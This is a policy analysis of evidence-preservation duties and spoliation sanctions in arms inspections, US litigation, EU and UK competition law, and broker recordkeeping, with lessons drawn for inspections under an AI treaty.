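Other provisions dealt with earlier disputes. Inspectors could seize documents and take them out of the country, and Iraq could not search their baggage. These rules would have settled the argument in the car park. The special procedures for presidential sites no longer applied, and a letter annexed to the resolution confirmed immediate access to sites once called sensitive. The letter, which the resolution made binding, also forbade Iraq to destroy any proscribed equipment or records unless inspectors had requested the destruction and were present.

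If inspectors declare an exclusion zone before they arrive, they warn the host which site they want to inspect. A host that means to cheat can then act while no inspectors are there to stop it. If inspectors wait until they are at the gate, they keep the surprise but miss anything removed before they got there. UNMOVIC's rules favoured surprise, so Iraq would learn that inspectors wanted to see an undeclared site only when they arrived there. The inspectors could also fly their own helicopters and drones, which would help them see whether anyone was breaking the freeze.

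Iraqi forces would still have had to stop the traffic themselves, as Kay had asked them to do in 1991. But disobedience might have had more serious consequences. Under Resolution 1441, any failure to cooperate fully would count as a further "material breach" and be reported to the Council, at a time when the United States was openly considering an invasion.

It is unclear whether UNMOVIC ever formally declared an exclusion zone, so there is little evidence of how well the power worked. The Congressional Research Service's *Iraq* reports that inspectors carried out 750 inspections at 550 sites between November 2002 and mid-March 2003, and that they made unannounced visits and collected documents.

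### Weapons that Iraq could not prove it had destroyed

By then the main dispute was about weapons that no longer existed. Iraq had destroyed much of its stock in 1991 without inspectors present and without adequate records. This violated Resolution 687, which required international supervision, and left Iraq unable to prove that it had disarmed.

UNSCOM had tried to settle the matter by drawing up a material balance, which compares what a state made or bought with what became of it. Suppose a state made 1,000 chemical shells. It can show that it fired 600, and inspectors watched it destroy another 250. It says it blew up the last 150 in the desert but has no record. The inspectors' figures are then 150 shells short, whether the state destroyed those shells or hid them.

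A gap of this kind is evidence of hidden weapons only to the extent that states with hidden weapons are more likely to have such gaps than states without them. A state that secretly destroyed its shells and kept no records would have much the same accounts as a state that had kept the shells. Searching the archives further would not have shown which had happened, though finding the shells or their remains might have.

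Iraq's past conduct made the innocent explanation hard to believe. In 1991 it denied having an enrichment programme just after inspectors had photographed the calutrons. It also denied having a biological weapons programme, which UNSCOM later showed to be fairly extensive, and it produced important papers only after a defection in 1995. There was therefore good reason to suspect that Iraq had hidden the missing records somewhere else.

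In December 2002 Iraq submitted a 12,000-page declaration in which it maintained that it had no forbidden weapons. The declaration largely repeated old material, and UNMOVIC and the IAEA called it incomplete. In March 2003 UNMOVIC drew up a list of "unresolved disarmament issues", a phrase that left open whether the weapons existed.

The American government was less cautious. Kerr (2002) reported in *UN Weapons Inspections Begin in Iraq* that Condoleezza Rice, the US national security adviser, had suggested in November that if Iraq denied having such weapons, it would be signaling that it was not ready to cooperate. On that view, even a true denial would count against Iraq. Washington also relied on intelligence reports, so the missing records were not its only grounds for suspicion.

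The United States and its allies invaded on March 19, 2003. The Iraq Survey Group then searched the country and published its findings in the *Duelfer Report* (2004). According to a Congressional Research Service summary (2004), American teams had made only minor finds of actual weapons. The report concluded that pre-war American assessments of Iraq's capabilities had been mostly wrong, but that the analysis of Saddam Hussein's intentions was probably accurate.

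People who took the missing records as a sign of guilt were right that Iraq had broken its obligations and lied about its past, but largely wrong that it still had the weapons. The inspectors' powers in 2002 could not have corrected that mistake on their own. An exclusion zone could keep existing documents from leaving a building, but it could not supply the records Iraq had failed to make when it destroyed weapons eleven years earlier.

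## When does a lawsuit oblige a company to stop deleting, and what follows if it does not?

In the United States, a company must stop deleting relevant records once it can reasonably foresee a lawsuit, often long before anyone files one. If it keeps deleting them, a federal court can remedy the harm to its opponent, for example by letting the jury hear about the loss. The court may presume that lost electronic data were unfavourable to the company only if the company meant to keep its opponent from using them. Inspectors in Iraq also had to judge why records were missing, since the gaps could reflect either hidden weapons or bad bookkeeping.

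### When the duty begins

In the United States, the duty to preserve evidence comes from court decisions. Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 37(e), in its present form since December 2015, sets out what federal courts may do after spoliation of electronic data. Spoliation means destroying, altering or failing to keep data that a party should have preserved. Grimm (2015) explains in *Amendments to the Federal Rules of Practice and Procedure* that the rule does not create the duty to preserve.

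The duty begins when litigation is reasonably foreseeable. A letter from a customer's lawyer or a serious accident at a factory might be enough. According to the rules committee's notes, which the website e-Discovery Team reprints, judges should consider how much notice the party had that a lawsuit was likely and that the information would be relevant. The committee cautions judges against hindsight because early warnings are often vague and the party may not know what to keep. The rule does not apply to anything the party lost before the duty began.

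The date the duty begins can therefore matter a lot. The US government sued Google over its search business in October 2020. In its motion for sanctions, the Justice Department argued that Google should have suspended automatic deletion in mid-2019, more than a year before the suit.

The duty covers material relevant to the expected lawsuit and within the party's control, which can include text messages on an employee's own phone. A company does not have to keep everything it holds, partly because preservation is expensive. A court can also spell out the duty in an order, as one did for OpenAI's chat logs in 2025.

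The committee wrote in 2006 that a party may not let automatic deletion run in order to destroy information it has to keep. The party may have to suspend the deletion.

### How a hold works and where it fails

A litigation hold is an organisation's internal instruction to suspend deletion because it expects a lawsuit or is already in one. Lawyers usually work out who is likely to have relevant material and send those people a written notice. Technical staff turn off automatic deletion and copy the relevant devices. Someone then has to check that people have complied.

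Nearly all of this went wrong at Sarissa Capital, an American hedge fund. Its founder, Alexander Denner, was also a director of the biotechnology company Bioverativ. In May 2017 the drugmaker Sanofi privately approached Denner about buying Bioverativ at a large premium, and within days Sarissa began buying Bioverativ shares. A shareholder later sued, in effect for insider trading. *Opinion Imposing Sanctions for Failure to Preserve Electronically Stored Information* (Laster, 2024), a Delaware judge's ruling, describes what happened to the text messages.

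In 2018 and 2019, Bioverativ, Sanofi and Sarissa each sent Denner a hold notice that covered texts on personal devices. Denner did nothing to preserve his texts, and later said they had disappeared when he changed phones in October 2021, shortly after the shareholder asked for documents. Sarissa's head trader left his phone set to delete texts after 30 days.

The general counsel, Mark DiPaolo, sent out Sarissa's notice and then searched Denner's phone himself, although any texts about the trades might have implicated DiPaolo too. DiPaolo's texts were also missing. He blamed the repair of a phone he had dropped into his swimming pool, but texts from the days after the repair were missing as well. Sarissa could have avoided these problems by copying the phones when the first notice arrived.

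Laster applied Delaware's version of the rule, under which recklessness is enough for the most severe sanctions. At trial the court would presume that Sarissa had traded on Sanofi's private approach. The defendants would need clear and convincing evidence to rebut this, instead of having to show only that their account was more likely than not. They also had to pay what the shareholder had spent on the dispute over the texts.

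### The questions in Rule 37(e)

A federal judge works through the questions below in order. Any of the answers in the first three rows ends the inquiry.

| Question | Answer | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Should the party have kept the data for this lawsuit? | No | No remedy under the rule |
| Did it take reasonable steps to keep them? | Yes | No remedy under the rule |
| Can further discovery restore or replace them? | Yes | The other side gets the replacement and nothing more |
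| Did the loss harm the other side's case? | Yes | Measures no greater than necessary to cure the harm |
| Did the party intend to deprive the other side of the data? | Yes | The judge may presume the data were unfavourable, tell the jury that it may or must do so, or end the case against the party |

Reasonable steps to preserve data need not be perfect. In the notes on e-Discovery Team, the committee says that a flooded computer room, a failed cloud service or a malicious software attack, for example, could destroy data that a party had taken care to preserve. Judges should also allow for a party's resources and its experience with lawsuits.

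Discovery, in which each side must hand over relevant evidence before trial, can often replace a lost file. The recipient of a deleted email, for example, may still have a copy. If no copy exists, the judge considers how important the information was, and may then exclude a particular item that the missing evidence might have contradicted or let both sides tell the jury about the loss. Barring the party that lost the file from offering any evidence for its central claim would usually go too far.

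If a party destroyed evidence to keep it from an opponent, the judge need not find separately that the loss harmed the other side, because the party presumably expected the evidence to help that side. The judge still does not have to impose a severe sanction, and should not if the lost data were unimportant.

Before 2015, federal appeals courts disagreed about whether carelessness was enough for an adverse inference, a conclusion that missing evidence would have counted against the party that lost it. Several courts thought it could be, according to *Rule 37(e)* (2015), an article in the legal journal Judicature. The committee objected that companies were spending too much on preservation because they feared severe sanctions. It also thought carelessness did not justify the inference, since the lost data might have helped either side.

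Intent matters because innocent companies lose records too. Suppose 20 of every 100 companies in a certain kind of lawsuit broke the law. If 60 percent of the guilty companies and 5 percent of the innocent ones lose their records, then 12 guilty and 4 innocent companies have records missing, and a company with missing records has a 75 percent chance of being guilty. If careless record-keeping is so common that 40 percent of the innocent companies lose theirs, the number of innocent companies with missing records rises to 32, and the probability of guilt falls to 27 percent. Requiring proof that the loss was intentional excludes most of those 32.

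A party that destroys evidence on purpose can claim it was careless, so judges infer intent from conduct. Sidley's *Notable Cases and Events in eDiscovery* (2025) describes a New York case in which Judge Richard Sullivan did this. Charles Oakley, a former basketball player, sued over his removal from Madison Square Garden in 2017, then lost every text message from before February 2022. He first testified that he had changed phones twice in eight years, and later said three times, but his phone company's records showed seven changes.

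Those records also showed that Oakley sent at least 826 texts in the three weeks after the incident, but not their contents. Sullivan found that Oakley knew of the duty but took no steps to save the texts, which was "so stunningly derelict as to evince intentionality". He allowed an adverse inference but refused to dismiss the case. Oakley's lawyers had also failed in their duty, because they had only put a paragraph about preservation in their contract with him and never checked whether he complied. Sullivan did not sanction them, because Oakley knew of the duty anyway.

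### Fourteen years of automatic deletion at Cincinnati Insurance

A federal court in Illinois applied the rule on July 22, 2026, in a dispute between Cincinnati Insurance and H.D. Smith, a drug wholesaler that wanted the insurer to cover lawsuits over opioids. *Illinois Federal Court Sanctions Insurer for Failing to Preserve Documents* (2026), by Morgan Lewis, a law firm that advises policyholders, summarizes the court's reasoning.

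The main issue was when Cincinnati's duty to preserve records began. In 2012, Cincinnati sued for a ruling that it did not have to defend H.D. Smith against an opioid lawsuit by West Virginia's attorney general. H.D. Smith brought the present case in 2022, over the many opioid lawsuits that followed. The court held that the duty began in 2012, because the 2012 and 2022 cases involved the same parties and similar issues, and Cincinnati could have foreseen more litigation.

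Cincinnati did not take reasonable steps. It issued a single hold during the earlier case and left automatic deletion running for emails and underwriting records. Cincinnati argued that its staff had saved the relevant emails in its claims system. The court replied that Cincinnati should have searched its employees' inboxes, which it could not do because the inboxes no longer existed and nothing could replace them.

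When considering intent, the court listed the occasions on which Cincinnati could have turned off deletion: when an appeals court ruled that it owed H.D. Smith a defence, when it began preparing for the later opioid lawsuits in 2019, when H.D. Smith sued it in 2022, and when the court then ordered it to produce documents. Cincinnati had told the court that the accusations rested on "half-truths and misstatements of fact", according to Law360's *H D Smith Wholesale Drug Company v. The Cincinnati Insurance Company*. The court concluded that Cincinnati had chosen to ignore its duty for over ten years.

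Because the court found intent, it could assume that the loss had harmed H.D. Smith. It ordered that the jury presume the missing records were unfavourable to Cincinnati, and that Cincinnati pay the costs of the sanctions motion. It refused to strike out some of Cincinnati's defences because enough evidence survived for H.D. Smith to argue its case.

In both the Oakley and Cincinnati cases, the judge inferred intent from years of inaction, without any message ordering the destruction of evidence. The committee had said, however, that even gross negligence does not justify an adverse inference. Whether inaction counts as gross negligence or intent seems to depend on how many reminders the party ignored.

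### Google's disappearing chats

In a September 2008 memo, Google's lawyer Kent Walker told staff to think twice before writing about "hot topics". He also announced that internal chats would be "off the record" by default, to avoid keeping them inadvertently. Google deleted such chats after 24 hours. A training course told employees that an off-the-record chat was better than an email because Google did not retain it in the same way. *Google Discovery Violations in United States v. Google (Ad Tech)*, a collection of court documents compiled by Ben Edelman, a critic of the company, quotes both the memo and the course.

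When lawsuits came, Google put employees under litigation holds but left chat history off by default. Employees had to decide whether each chat was relevant and, if so, turn its history on. Many instead kept relevant chats unrecorded. In January 2020, an employee under a hold suggested an unrecorded chat that would leave out a colleague because he was also under a hold.

Google had meanwhile assured the Justice Department that its hold "suspends auto-deletion". But according to filings in Ben Edelman's *Google Discovery Violations in United States v. Google (Search)*, Google kept deleting until February 8, 2023, and changed the default for employees under holds a week after the government said it would seek sanctions.

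Three federal judges considered the practice in separate antitrust cases. In San Francisco, James Donato heard a case over Google's app store that Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, brought and won. Donato ruled in March 2023 that Google was free to choose any retention period for its chats, but that after the lawsuits began it "fell strikingly short" of its duty to preserve them, Courthouse News reported. He later told the jury that it could infer that the deleted chats would have been unfavourable to Google, according to The Blaze. This inference was optional, unlike the one in the Cincinnati case.

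Judge Amit Mehta, who decided the search case in Washington without a jury, ruled in August 2024 that Google had broken antitrust law. He declined to impose sanctions because they would not have changed his view of its liability, but he said that he was not condoning the deletions. The Star's *In landmark Google ruling, a warning to companies about preserving evidence* (2024) quotes his warning that a company that leaves preservation to its employees "does so at its own peril".

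Judge Leonie Brinkema also sat without a jury when she heard the advertising case in Virginia. At a hearing in August 2024 she called Walker's memo an "incredible smoking gun". According to NTD's *Google Violated Antitrust Law With Ad Tech Business, Court Rules*, she ruled against Google on much of the case in April 2025 and said its disregard of the rules on evidence "may well be sanctionable", but that she did not need to decide the question.

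The judges mostly agreed about Google's conduct. Donato had to tell a jury how to treat the missing chats, whereas Mehta and Brinkema decided the facts themselves and had enough other evidence to find against Google. Presuming that lost evidence was unfavorable to the party that failed to keep it adds little as a sanction when that party is going to lose anyway. It is more useful in a close case, where the lost evidence might have decided the outcome.

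Google argued that it had taken reasonable steps, that the government had objected too late, and that nobody had shown that any relevant chats were missing. The last point is hard to rebut directly, since the chats no longer exist. The government's best evidence was indirect. For at least two trial witnesses, the number of substantive chats rose eightfold after Google stopped deleting chats automatically.

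The deletions may have helped Google even though it lost. Mehta remarked that the case lacked the openly anticompetitive messages found in earlier cases such as Microsoft's, and thought this unsurprising given how well Google had trained its staff. Brinkema pointed out that if Google had kept chats by default, the government could have seen that someone had deleted one and asked why. Because chats were instead deleted automatically after a day, an employee could hide something without doing anything suspicious.

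Other plaintiffs have since tried to use these findings. In May 2025, a group suing over Google's advertising business asked a New York court for permission to seek an adverse inference, according to Ben Edelman's *Google Discovery Violations in In re Google Digital Advertising Antitrust Litigation*. The deletions may therefore cause Google to lose cases that it could otherwise have won.

### How often courts impose sanctions

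Judges deny most of the motions for spoliation sanctions that they rule on. The Federal Judicial Center's *Motions for Sanctions Based Upon Spoliation of Evidence in Civil Cases* (2011) examined lawsuits filed in 19 federal district courts in 2007 and 2008. Where electronic data were at issue, judges granted 23 percent of the motions, denied 44 percent and did not rule on the rest, so 34 percent of the motions with a ruling succeeded. When judges imposed a sanction over electronic data, it included an adverse inference in 57 percent of cases. Only one party in the study lost its case outright as a sanction, and that was over physical evidence.

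Motions over lost electronic data then became more common and more successful. The law firm Gibson Dunn counted 89 federal cases with such motions in 2009 and 150 in 2011, according to Logikcull, which sells software for handling electronic evidence. Logikcull's *ProPublica Report Probes End of Sanctions* gives a success rate of nearly 60 percent for 2010 to 2012 and 63 percent for 2014. By 2018, three years after the amendment, the rate had fallen to 36 percent.

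*How rule revisions and growing expertise are "de-risking" eDiscovery* reports Logikcull's survey of 684 court opinions. In the three years after the amendment, judges wholly rejected 68 percent of requests for the sanctions that now require intent, and partly rejected another 12 percent. The share wholly rejected was only slightly lower for lesser sanctions, at 65 percent.

The figures for 2007–2008 and 2018 are not directly comparable, so their similarity does not show a return to normal. The judicial study started from lawsuits, while Logikcull counted opinions, and judges do not write an opinion on every motion. Companies may also have become better at preserving data, but the amendment probably accounts for part of the fall. Allman (2017) concluded from the early decisions that courts would have granted a substantial number of the failed requests under the old law. He also found more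 than seventy opinions in which judges did not mention the rule although it could have applied. Fifteen decisions had ordered adverse inferences, and at least twelve of them would probably have gone the other way under the rule.

None of these figures measures how often companies destroy evidence without anyone noticing. An opponent has to suspect that something is missing before it can ask for a sanction.

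### Applying the rule to inspections between states

A treaty could set a clearer starting date for the duty to preserve records than American law does. If the duty began with the inspection request, nobody would have to argue about what a government had foreseen, as the parties argued over 2012 in the Cincinnati case. But the government could lawfully delete anything until the request came, even if it knew one was coming. If the duty began with the notice of concern in the 2025 draft treaty, it would still have a definite starting date, and it would cover the five days allowed for clarification.

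Replacing lost data would be much harder under the treaty than in a lawsuit. Madison Square Garden could demand Oakley's records from his phone company, which had no reason to protect him. Companies under the suspected government's control would probably hold the records of a secret training run. Foreign chip suppliers might know something, but the treaty would have to oblige their governments to obtain it.

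Inspectors would find intent even harder to prove. Google's opponents could quote Walker's memo because American courts make parties hand over internal documents, and Oakley's contradictions came out because he had to testify. If inspectors found a gap in a data center's logs, they would usually have only the operator's explanation. If the treaty required them to prove intent, a government could delete the logs and blame a software fault.

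American courts can enforce the duty to preserve records against their own government. In September 2026 Judge Susan Illston found that Karen Evans, a former acting head of the federal disaster agency FEMA, had deleted messages on the app Signal to keep them from people suing the government. The ruling, quoted in Burris's *Trump officials caught 'intentionally destroying' evidence during court battle*, entitled the plaintiffs to a presumption that the messages were unfavourable to the government. Evans had shortened the deletion timer on one chat after becoming a defendant. Another official, Joseph Guy, reinstalled the app, which wiped his messages, while he was under a court order to search his phone for them. Unlike a government facing foreign inspectors, these officials answered to an independent court that could order searches and question them.

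Laster's approach in Delaware would suit a treaty better than a test of intent. Inspectors would have to show that a particular record should exist and that the state could not produce it. That showing would create a presumption of a specific fact, such as that the chips had run a forbidden training job, which the state could rebut only with clear and convincing evidence. This would be fair only if honest states rarely lost such records. Such a presumption would have led to the wrong answer in Iraq. The treaty would therefore have to name in advance a small set of records that are easy to keep.

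Someone would also have to apply the presumption quickly. The Cincinnati ruling came fourteen years after the insurer's duty began, whereas a state worried about a dangerous AI model might need an answer within days. A judge can sanction a party without its consent, but if the draft treaty's Executive Council had to decide by consensus, as it does when calling for an inspection, an accused member could block the decision. Each of the other states would then have to decide for itself what the missing records meant.

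## How do EU competition inspectors keep evidence in place once they arrive?

The European Commission can inspect a company without warning in a competition case. From the moment officials arrive, the company must preserve the evidence, most of which the officials have not yet reached. They seal rooms, block email accounts and copy devices, and the Commission can fine a company that interferes. Some companies have still done so, including one where a senior employee deleted messages to and from a competitor after the inspection had begun.

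The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the EU's bans on cartels and on abuse of a dominant market position. Its inspection powers come from Regulation 1/2003, which took effect in May 2004.

### From reception to the server room

The inspectors bring a formal decision under Article 20(4) of the regulation. It must state the subject and purpose of the inspection, the starting date, the possible penalties and the company's right to challenge the decision in court. The company must submit to the inspection. It may call a lawyer, but the inspectors will wait only a short time for one. They may not force their way in, but if the company refuses them entry, the national authorities must help, with police if necessary.

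The inspectors may examine and copy business records and ask staff to explain them. Article 20(2)(d) also lets them seal premises and records for as long as the inspection requires, which should normally be no more than 72 hours. They mostly use seals overnight, to secure papers they have not finished reading.

Inspectors need to act more quickly to preserve electronic records. They usually ask the company's technical staff to block certain employees' email accounts, disconnect some computers from the network and give the inspectors administrator rights. They collect laptops and phones, copy the contents and search the copies with their own forensic software. If they run out of time, they can take a copy to Brussels in a sealed envelope and finish the search there with the company's representatives present.

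Inspectors can examine private phones if their owners also use them for work. The law firm Steptoe notes in its analysis of one of these cases that the Commission's powers can also extend to employees' homes and cars. Inspectors need permission from a national court before inspecting a home.

An inspector cannot collect 40 phones at once, and employees keep their phones until asked for them. A notice gap therefore remains even when the inspectors have no travel time. It lasts from the moment an employee hears that inspectors are in the building until they take that employee's phone, which could be ten minutes or most of a day.

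During that interval, the Commission relies on the company's own obligations. The European Commission's *Questions and answers on the Commission's decision to fine IFF* (2024) describes a duty of active cooperation, under which a company must provide all information on the subject of the investigation. After receiving the inspection decision, the company must also act with particular diligence and take all appropriate measures to preserve its evidence. A kill switch like Uber's would breach both obligations.

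Under Article 23(1), the Commission may fine a company up to 1 percent of its total annual turnover if, intentionally or negligently, it refuses to submit to the inspection, produces incomplete records or breaks a seal. The ceiling for the cartel or abuse itself is 10 percent under Article 23(2), so a guilty company may be tempted to obstruct the inspection and risk the smaller fine.

### Broken seals at E.ON and Suez

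On the evening of May 29, 2006, inspectors in Munich locked the documents they had selected in a room at E.ON Energie, part of the German energy group E.ON, and stuck a plastic seal across the door. Peeling off this kind of seal leaves the film intact but makes the word "VOID" appear on its surface, and pressing the film back down does not remove the word. The next morning, the inspectors found "VOID" showing on the seal.

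E.ON denied that anyone had opened the door. It suggested that a cleaner might have wiped the seal with a strong cleaning product, that vibrations might have disturbed it, or that the film was too old to be reliable. The inspectors had not yet catalogued the papers in the room, so they could not tell whether any were missing.

The Commission fined E.ON €38 million in 2008 over a broken seal, and the EU's courts upheld the fine in 2010 and 2012. The Commission had to prove that the seal was broken and that E.ON had been at least negligent, but not that anyone had entered the room or removed a document. E.ON was responsible for keeping people, including cleaners, away from the seal.

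Under EU rules, breaking a seal is an offence in itself, so the Commission did not have to show what evidence was lost. An American judge applying Rule 37(e) would have started with that question, and nobody could have answered it. But the EU consequence is also narrower, because the Commission fined E.ON €38 million for the broken seal and did not presume that the papers in the room would have proved an infringement. A company that had removed a decisive document would have kept it out of the case by paying that fine.

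A seal on an office door was also broken in April 2010, during an inspection at Lyonnaise des Eaux, a French water company owned by Suez Environnement. The companies immediately accepted that an employee had broken it but said it was unintentional, and they gave the Commission more help than they had to. In 2011 the Commission fined them €8 million, or 0.065 percent of turnover, less than half of E.ON's percentage.

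### A changed password at EPH

Inspectors cannot put a physical seal on an email account, but they may ask the company to block it. When they inspected the Czech energy company Energetický a průmyslový holding (EPH) in Prague in November 2009, they asked its technical staff to block the accounts of several key people. The staff set new passwords that only the inspectors were supposed to know.

On the second day, the inspectors discovered that someone had changed the password on one account during the first day so that its owner could use it again. On the third day, they learned that an employee had asked the technical department to divert incoming messages away from blocked accounts. The messages went to a server and never appeared in the inboxes the inspectors were searching.

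The Commission fined EPH and a related company, EP Investment Advisors, €2.5 million in 2012. It treated the unblocked account as negligence and the diversion as intentional. The EU's General Court rejected the companies' appeal in 2014. The inspectors' loss of exclusive access to the account was enough to establish a breach. As with E.ON's seal, the Commission did not need to show that anyone had deleted or altered a message.

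The inspectors at EPH relied on the company's own technical staff to block accounts, and those staff could unblock an account as soon as a colleague asked. To control a company's computers, inspectors would have to be the only people with administrator rights, which is hard to arrange without stopping the business.

### Deleted messages at IFF

In 2023 the Commission inspected International Flavors & Fragrances (IFF), an American company that makes scents for consumer products. The inspectors asked several employees for their phones. After hearing about the inspection, one senior employee whom the Commission was investigating deleted WhatsApp messages exchanged with a competitor, then handed over the phone without mentioning the deletion.

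The Commission's forensic specialists found traces on the phone showing that someone had deleted data after IFF received the inspection decision. IFF admitted the deletion on the spot and helped to restore the messages the same day. The Commission says its team recovered the deleted data.

The European Commission fined IFF even though the deleted messages were recovered. In its view, the company had produced incomplete records when it handed over the phone, and restoring them later could not undo that. If recovery had cancelled the offence, an employee could have deleted messages knowing that they would be no worse off if the messages were recovered.

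The Commission initially set the fine at 0.3 percent of IFF's turnover, or more than €30 million according to Steptoe. It took into account that a senior employee had made the deletion intentionally and that the inspectors had to discover it themselves. It then halved the fine because IFF had cooperated during the inspection and afterwards acknowledged its liability. IFF paid €15.9 million in 2024. The Commission modelled this procedure on cartel settlements, where the discount is only 10 percent.

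The drawback of a discount as large as 50 percent is that it makes getting caught cheaper. But it also gives a company a reason to turn against an employee who has deleted something, when the company's help is most useful. IFF's staff helped to restore the messages that day, though they could have argued for days about access to the phone.

| Company | What happened | Fine | Share of turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
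| E.ON | Seal broken overnight | €38 million | 0.14% |
| Suez and Lyonnaise des Eaux | Seal broken on an office door | €8 million | 0.065% |
| EPH and EP Investment Advisors | Blocked account reopened, incoming email diverted | €2.5 million | 0.25% |
| IFF | WhatsApp messages deleted | €15.9 million | 0.15% |

None of these fines came near the 1 percent ceiling. The European Commission says tampering fines should be high enough that companies do not gain by risking one to avoid a larger cartel fine. For a company of IFF's size, though, the maximum fine would have been about €106 million for obstruction and about €1.06 billion for an infringement.

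### What surprise did and did not achieve

IFF's employee destroyed evidence even though the company had no warning before the inspectors arrived. Steptoe also cites a 2019 Dutch fine of €1.8 million for similar conduct, and Polish fines in 2023 totalling about €2.6 million on two companies that deleted WhatsApp messages during an inspection over the price of coffee machines.

Paper records are also at risk during an inspection. In a cartel case over professional videotapes, which the Commission decided in 2007, a Sony employee shredded documents while the inspectors were there. The Commission raised Sony's cartel fine by 30 percent instead of imposing a separate fine for obstruction. It could do this only because it had enough other evidence to prove the cartel.

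Inspectors therefore still need a preservation duty even when they arrive quickly. Without one, IFF's employee would have been free to clear the phone until an inspector tried to examine it, and the Commission would have had no offence to punish. The E.ON and EPH cases are weaker evidence for this, since nobody established that either company had lost any records.

Arriving unannounced still helped the inspectors a great deal. They got the phone soon after the employee deleted the messages, when they could still recover them. Deleted messages often remain in a phone's storage until new data overwrite them. With two days' notice, the employee could have kept deleting messages, reset the phone or lost it, as Alexander Denner and his colleagues at Sarissa did with theirs. The Commission would then have depended on the competitor having kept its copies.

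Like the American figures on sanctions, this list of fines omits violations that nobody detected, such as deleting messages from a phone the inspectors never asked to see.

Once the deletion was discovered, the threat of a fine also gave IFF a reason to help inspectors restore what was deleted, even if that went against its employee's interests. Technical staff at a data center would have no such reason to help foreign inspectors if their own government had ordered the deletion.

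### Ordering a company to preserve evidence

Regulation 1/2003 gives the Commission no express power to order a company to preserve evidence. The duty that bound IFF comes from case law and begins when the company receives the inspection decision. The European Commission's *EU Antitrust procedural rules* (2025) explains that digitalisation has challenged tools designed for paper-based investigations, and the Commission is now revising the regulation. One option is a preservation order, which could require a company to secure specific data.

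Such an order could be useful when no inspectors are coming. The Commission conducts much of an investigation through written questions, and a company that receives them may be automatically deleting the chats that contain the answers. An order could specify those chats and the employees who wrote them, whereas today the company has to work out for itself what to keep.

Companies and their lawyers disagreed about a new power to order preservation when the Commission consulted them in 2025. According to Hogan Lovells, an international law firm, one group saw no need for it because the case law already requires preservation, and asked for guidance on how to comply. This group also worried about the cost of changing computer systems and about orders that kept widening or reached data outside the EU. Others thought an order would be less intrusive than a surprise inspection and would make the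 law's requirements clearer. Noerr's *Reform of Regulation 1/2003* (2026) also reports that supporters expected more efficient investigations, while companies feared additional technical costs and administrative work.

The European Commission reported in *Revision of Regulation 1/2003* (2025), a presentation to officials from the member states, that national competition authorities broadly supported preservation orders. The other respondents had mixed views on most topics and generally wanted any new investigative power to come with safeguards.

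Case law already requires a company under inspection to preserve evidence, but that only partly removes the need for a specific order. A company with 5,000 employees and dozens of messaging systems may honestly not know how much it has to save. An order that specified this would settle the question and make a later excuse much harder to believe. For instance, Cincinnati Insurance could not have argued that its claims system held everything relevant if an order had named its employees' inboxes.

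The comparison with surprise inspections is more doubtful. As with the Council of Europe's orders in cybercrime cases, much depends on whether the holder of the records can be trusted. An order sent in advance would give a company that means to cheat the warning that a surprise inspection avoids. The Commission would do better to serve the order at the door, together with the inspection decision, or to use it on companies that already know about the investigation.

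The Commission planned to adopt its proposal in the third quarter of 2026, but it is unclear whether it did. A delay would not be unusual. About a quarter of the initiatives it had announced were still outstanding at the end of August, according to *The policy priorities of the von der Leyen II Commission* (Sheil, 2026). Even on the original schedule, the Commission expected to consult the European Parliament until mid-2027, and the member states' governments would adopt the new rules in 2027 or 2028. The power is unlikely to exist in competition cases before then, although the Commission already sends retention orders to large online platforms under a separate law.

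### The British duty starts earlier

The United Kingdom has put a preservation duty into statute. Section 25B of the Competition Act 1998, in force since January 2025, applies to anyone who knows or suspects that the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) is carrying out an investigation, or is likely to. That person must not falsify, conceal or destroy a document they know or suspect would be relevant, and must not let anyone else do so. If a business breaks the duty without a reasonable excuse, the CMA can fine it up to 1 percent of its worldwide turnover.

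Suppose a company in a cartel confesses to the authorities on Monday, and a friend at that company warns a manager at a second company. The manager deletes a year of messages on Tuesday, and inspectors arrive on Thursday. The manager broke the law if the inspectors are from the CMA, but if they are from the Commission, the deletion falls outside the duty it described in the IFF case, which would begin on Thursday.

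The British duty, like the American one, can start before any official notice, but it depends on what the person actually knew or suspected, not on what they should have foreseen. The CMA would have to prove that the manager had received the warning, perhaps from a phone record or the friend. The Commission's task is much easier because it knows the exact minute when it handed over its decision.

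A treaty on AI could borrow the British starting point. The duty would then cover a government that learns of an inspection through its spies or through its seat on the body that approves inspections. The seat would be easy to prove, but to show that the government had learned of the plan from a spy, the accusing state might have to reveal how it knew. It may prefer to lose the argument rather than reveal this.

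## What do rules that require records at all times add to a freeze?

When a rule requires records at all times, nobody has to prove when a suspect learned that inspectors were coming. The evidence should already exist when the request arrives, so a party with something to hide has to tamper with a record it has already made. American stockbrokers have had such a duty since the 1940s. In recent years their regulator has fined them more than $2 billion, mostly over messages they never added to their records.

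A standing duty also makes a missing record easier to judge. Judge Donato accepted that, until the lawsuits began, Google could delete its chats after any period it chose. A stockbroker that deleted its business chats after a day would break the law even if nobody sued. The regulator would not have to show what the chats contained or why they were gone.

A duty to keep records at all times closes the notice gap only if an outsider receives a copy of each record as soon as the party makes it. A party that holds the only copy can still destroy it, but inspectors will know that the record should exist.

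### What an American broker must keep

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, sets out the duty in two rules. Rule 17a-3 lists records that a broker-dealer, a firm that trades securities for customers or itself, must create. Rule 17a-4 requires the firm to preserve those records and many others. The current text of Rule 17a-4 is in *Records to be preserved by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers* on eCFR, the US government's online edition of its regulations.

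| Record | Minimum period |
|---|---|
| Main trading records and ledgers | 6 years |
| Business communications, bank statements, written agreements | 3 years |
| Terms on which a customer opened an account | 6 years after the account closes |
| Reports that check customer accounts for unusual activity | 18 months |
| Minute books and articles of incorporation | Life of the firm and any successor |

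The firm has to keep the records in the first two rows easily accessible for the first two years. The rule on communications covers everything the firm sends or receives about its business, including internal memos, so employees do not have to decide, as Google's did, whether a message might matter to a future case.

A firm that stops being a broker-dealer must still keep its existing records until the retention periods run out.

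### Unalterable storage or an audit trail

According to the SEC's *Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers*, broker-dealers that kept records electronically once had to store them in a format that nobody could rewrite or erase, known as "write once, read many", or WORM. A firm could add a correction later but could not remove the original entry.

In 2022 the SEC added a second option. Its chair explained in *Statement on Final Rule Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements* that technology had changed a great deal in the 25 years since the last update. A firm may now use ordinary storage that allows changes, provided the system keeps a complete, time-stamped audit trail. The trail must include every modification and deletion, when it happened, who made it where applicable, and enough information to re-create the original.

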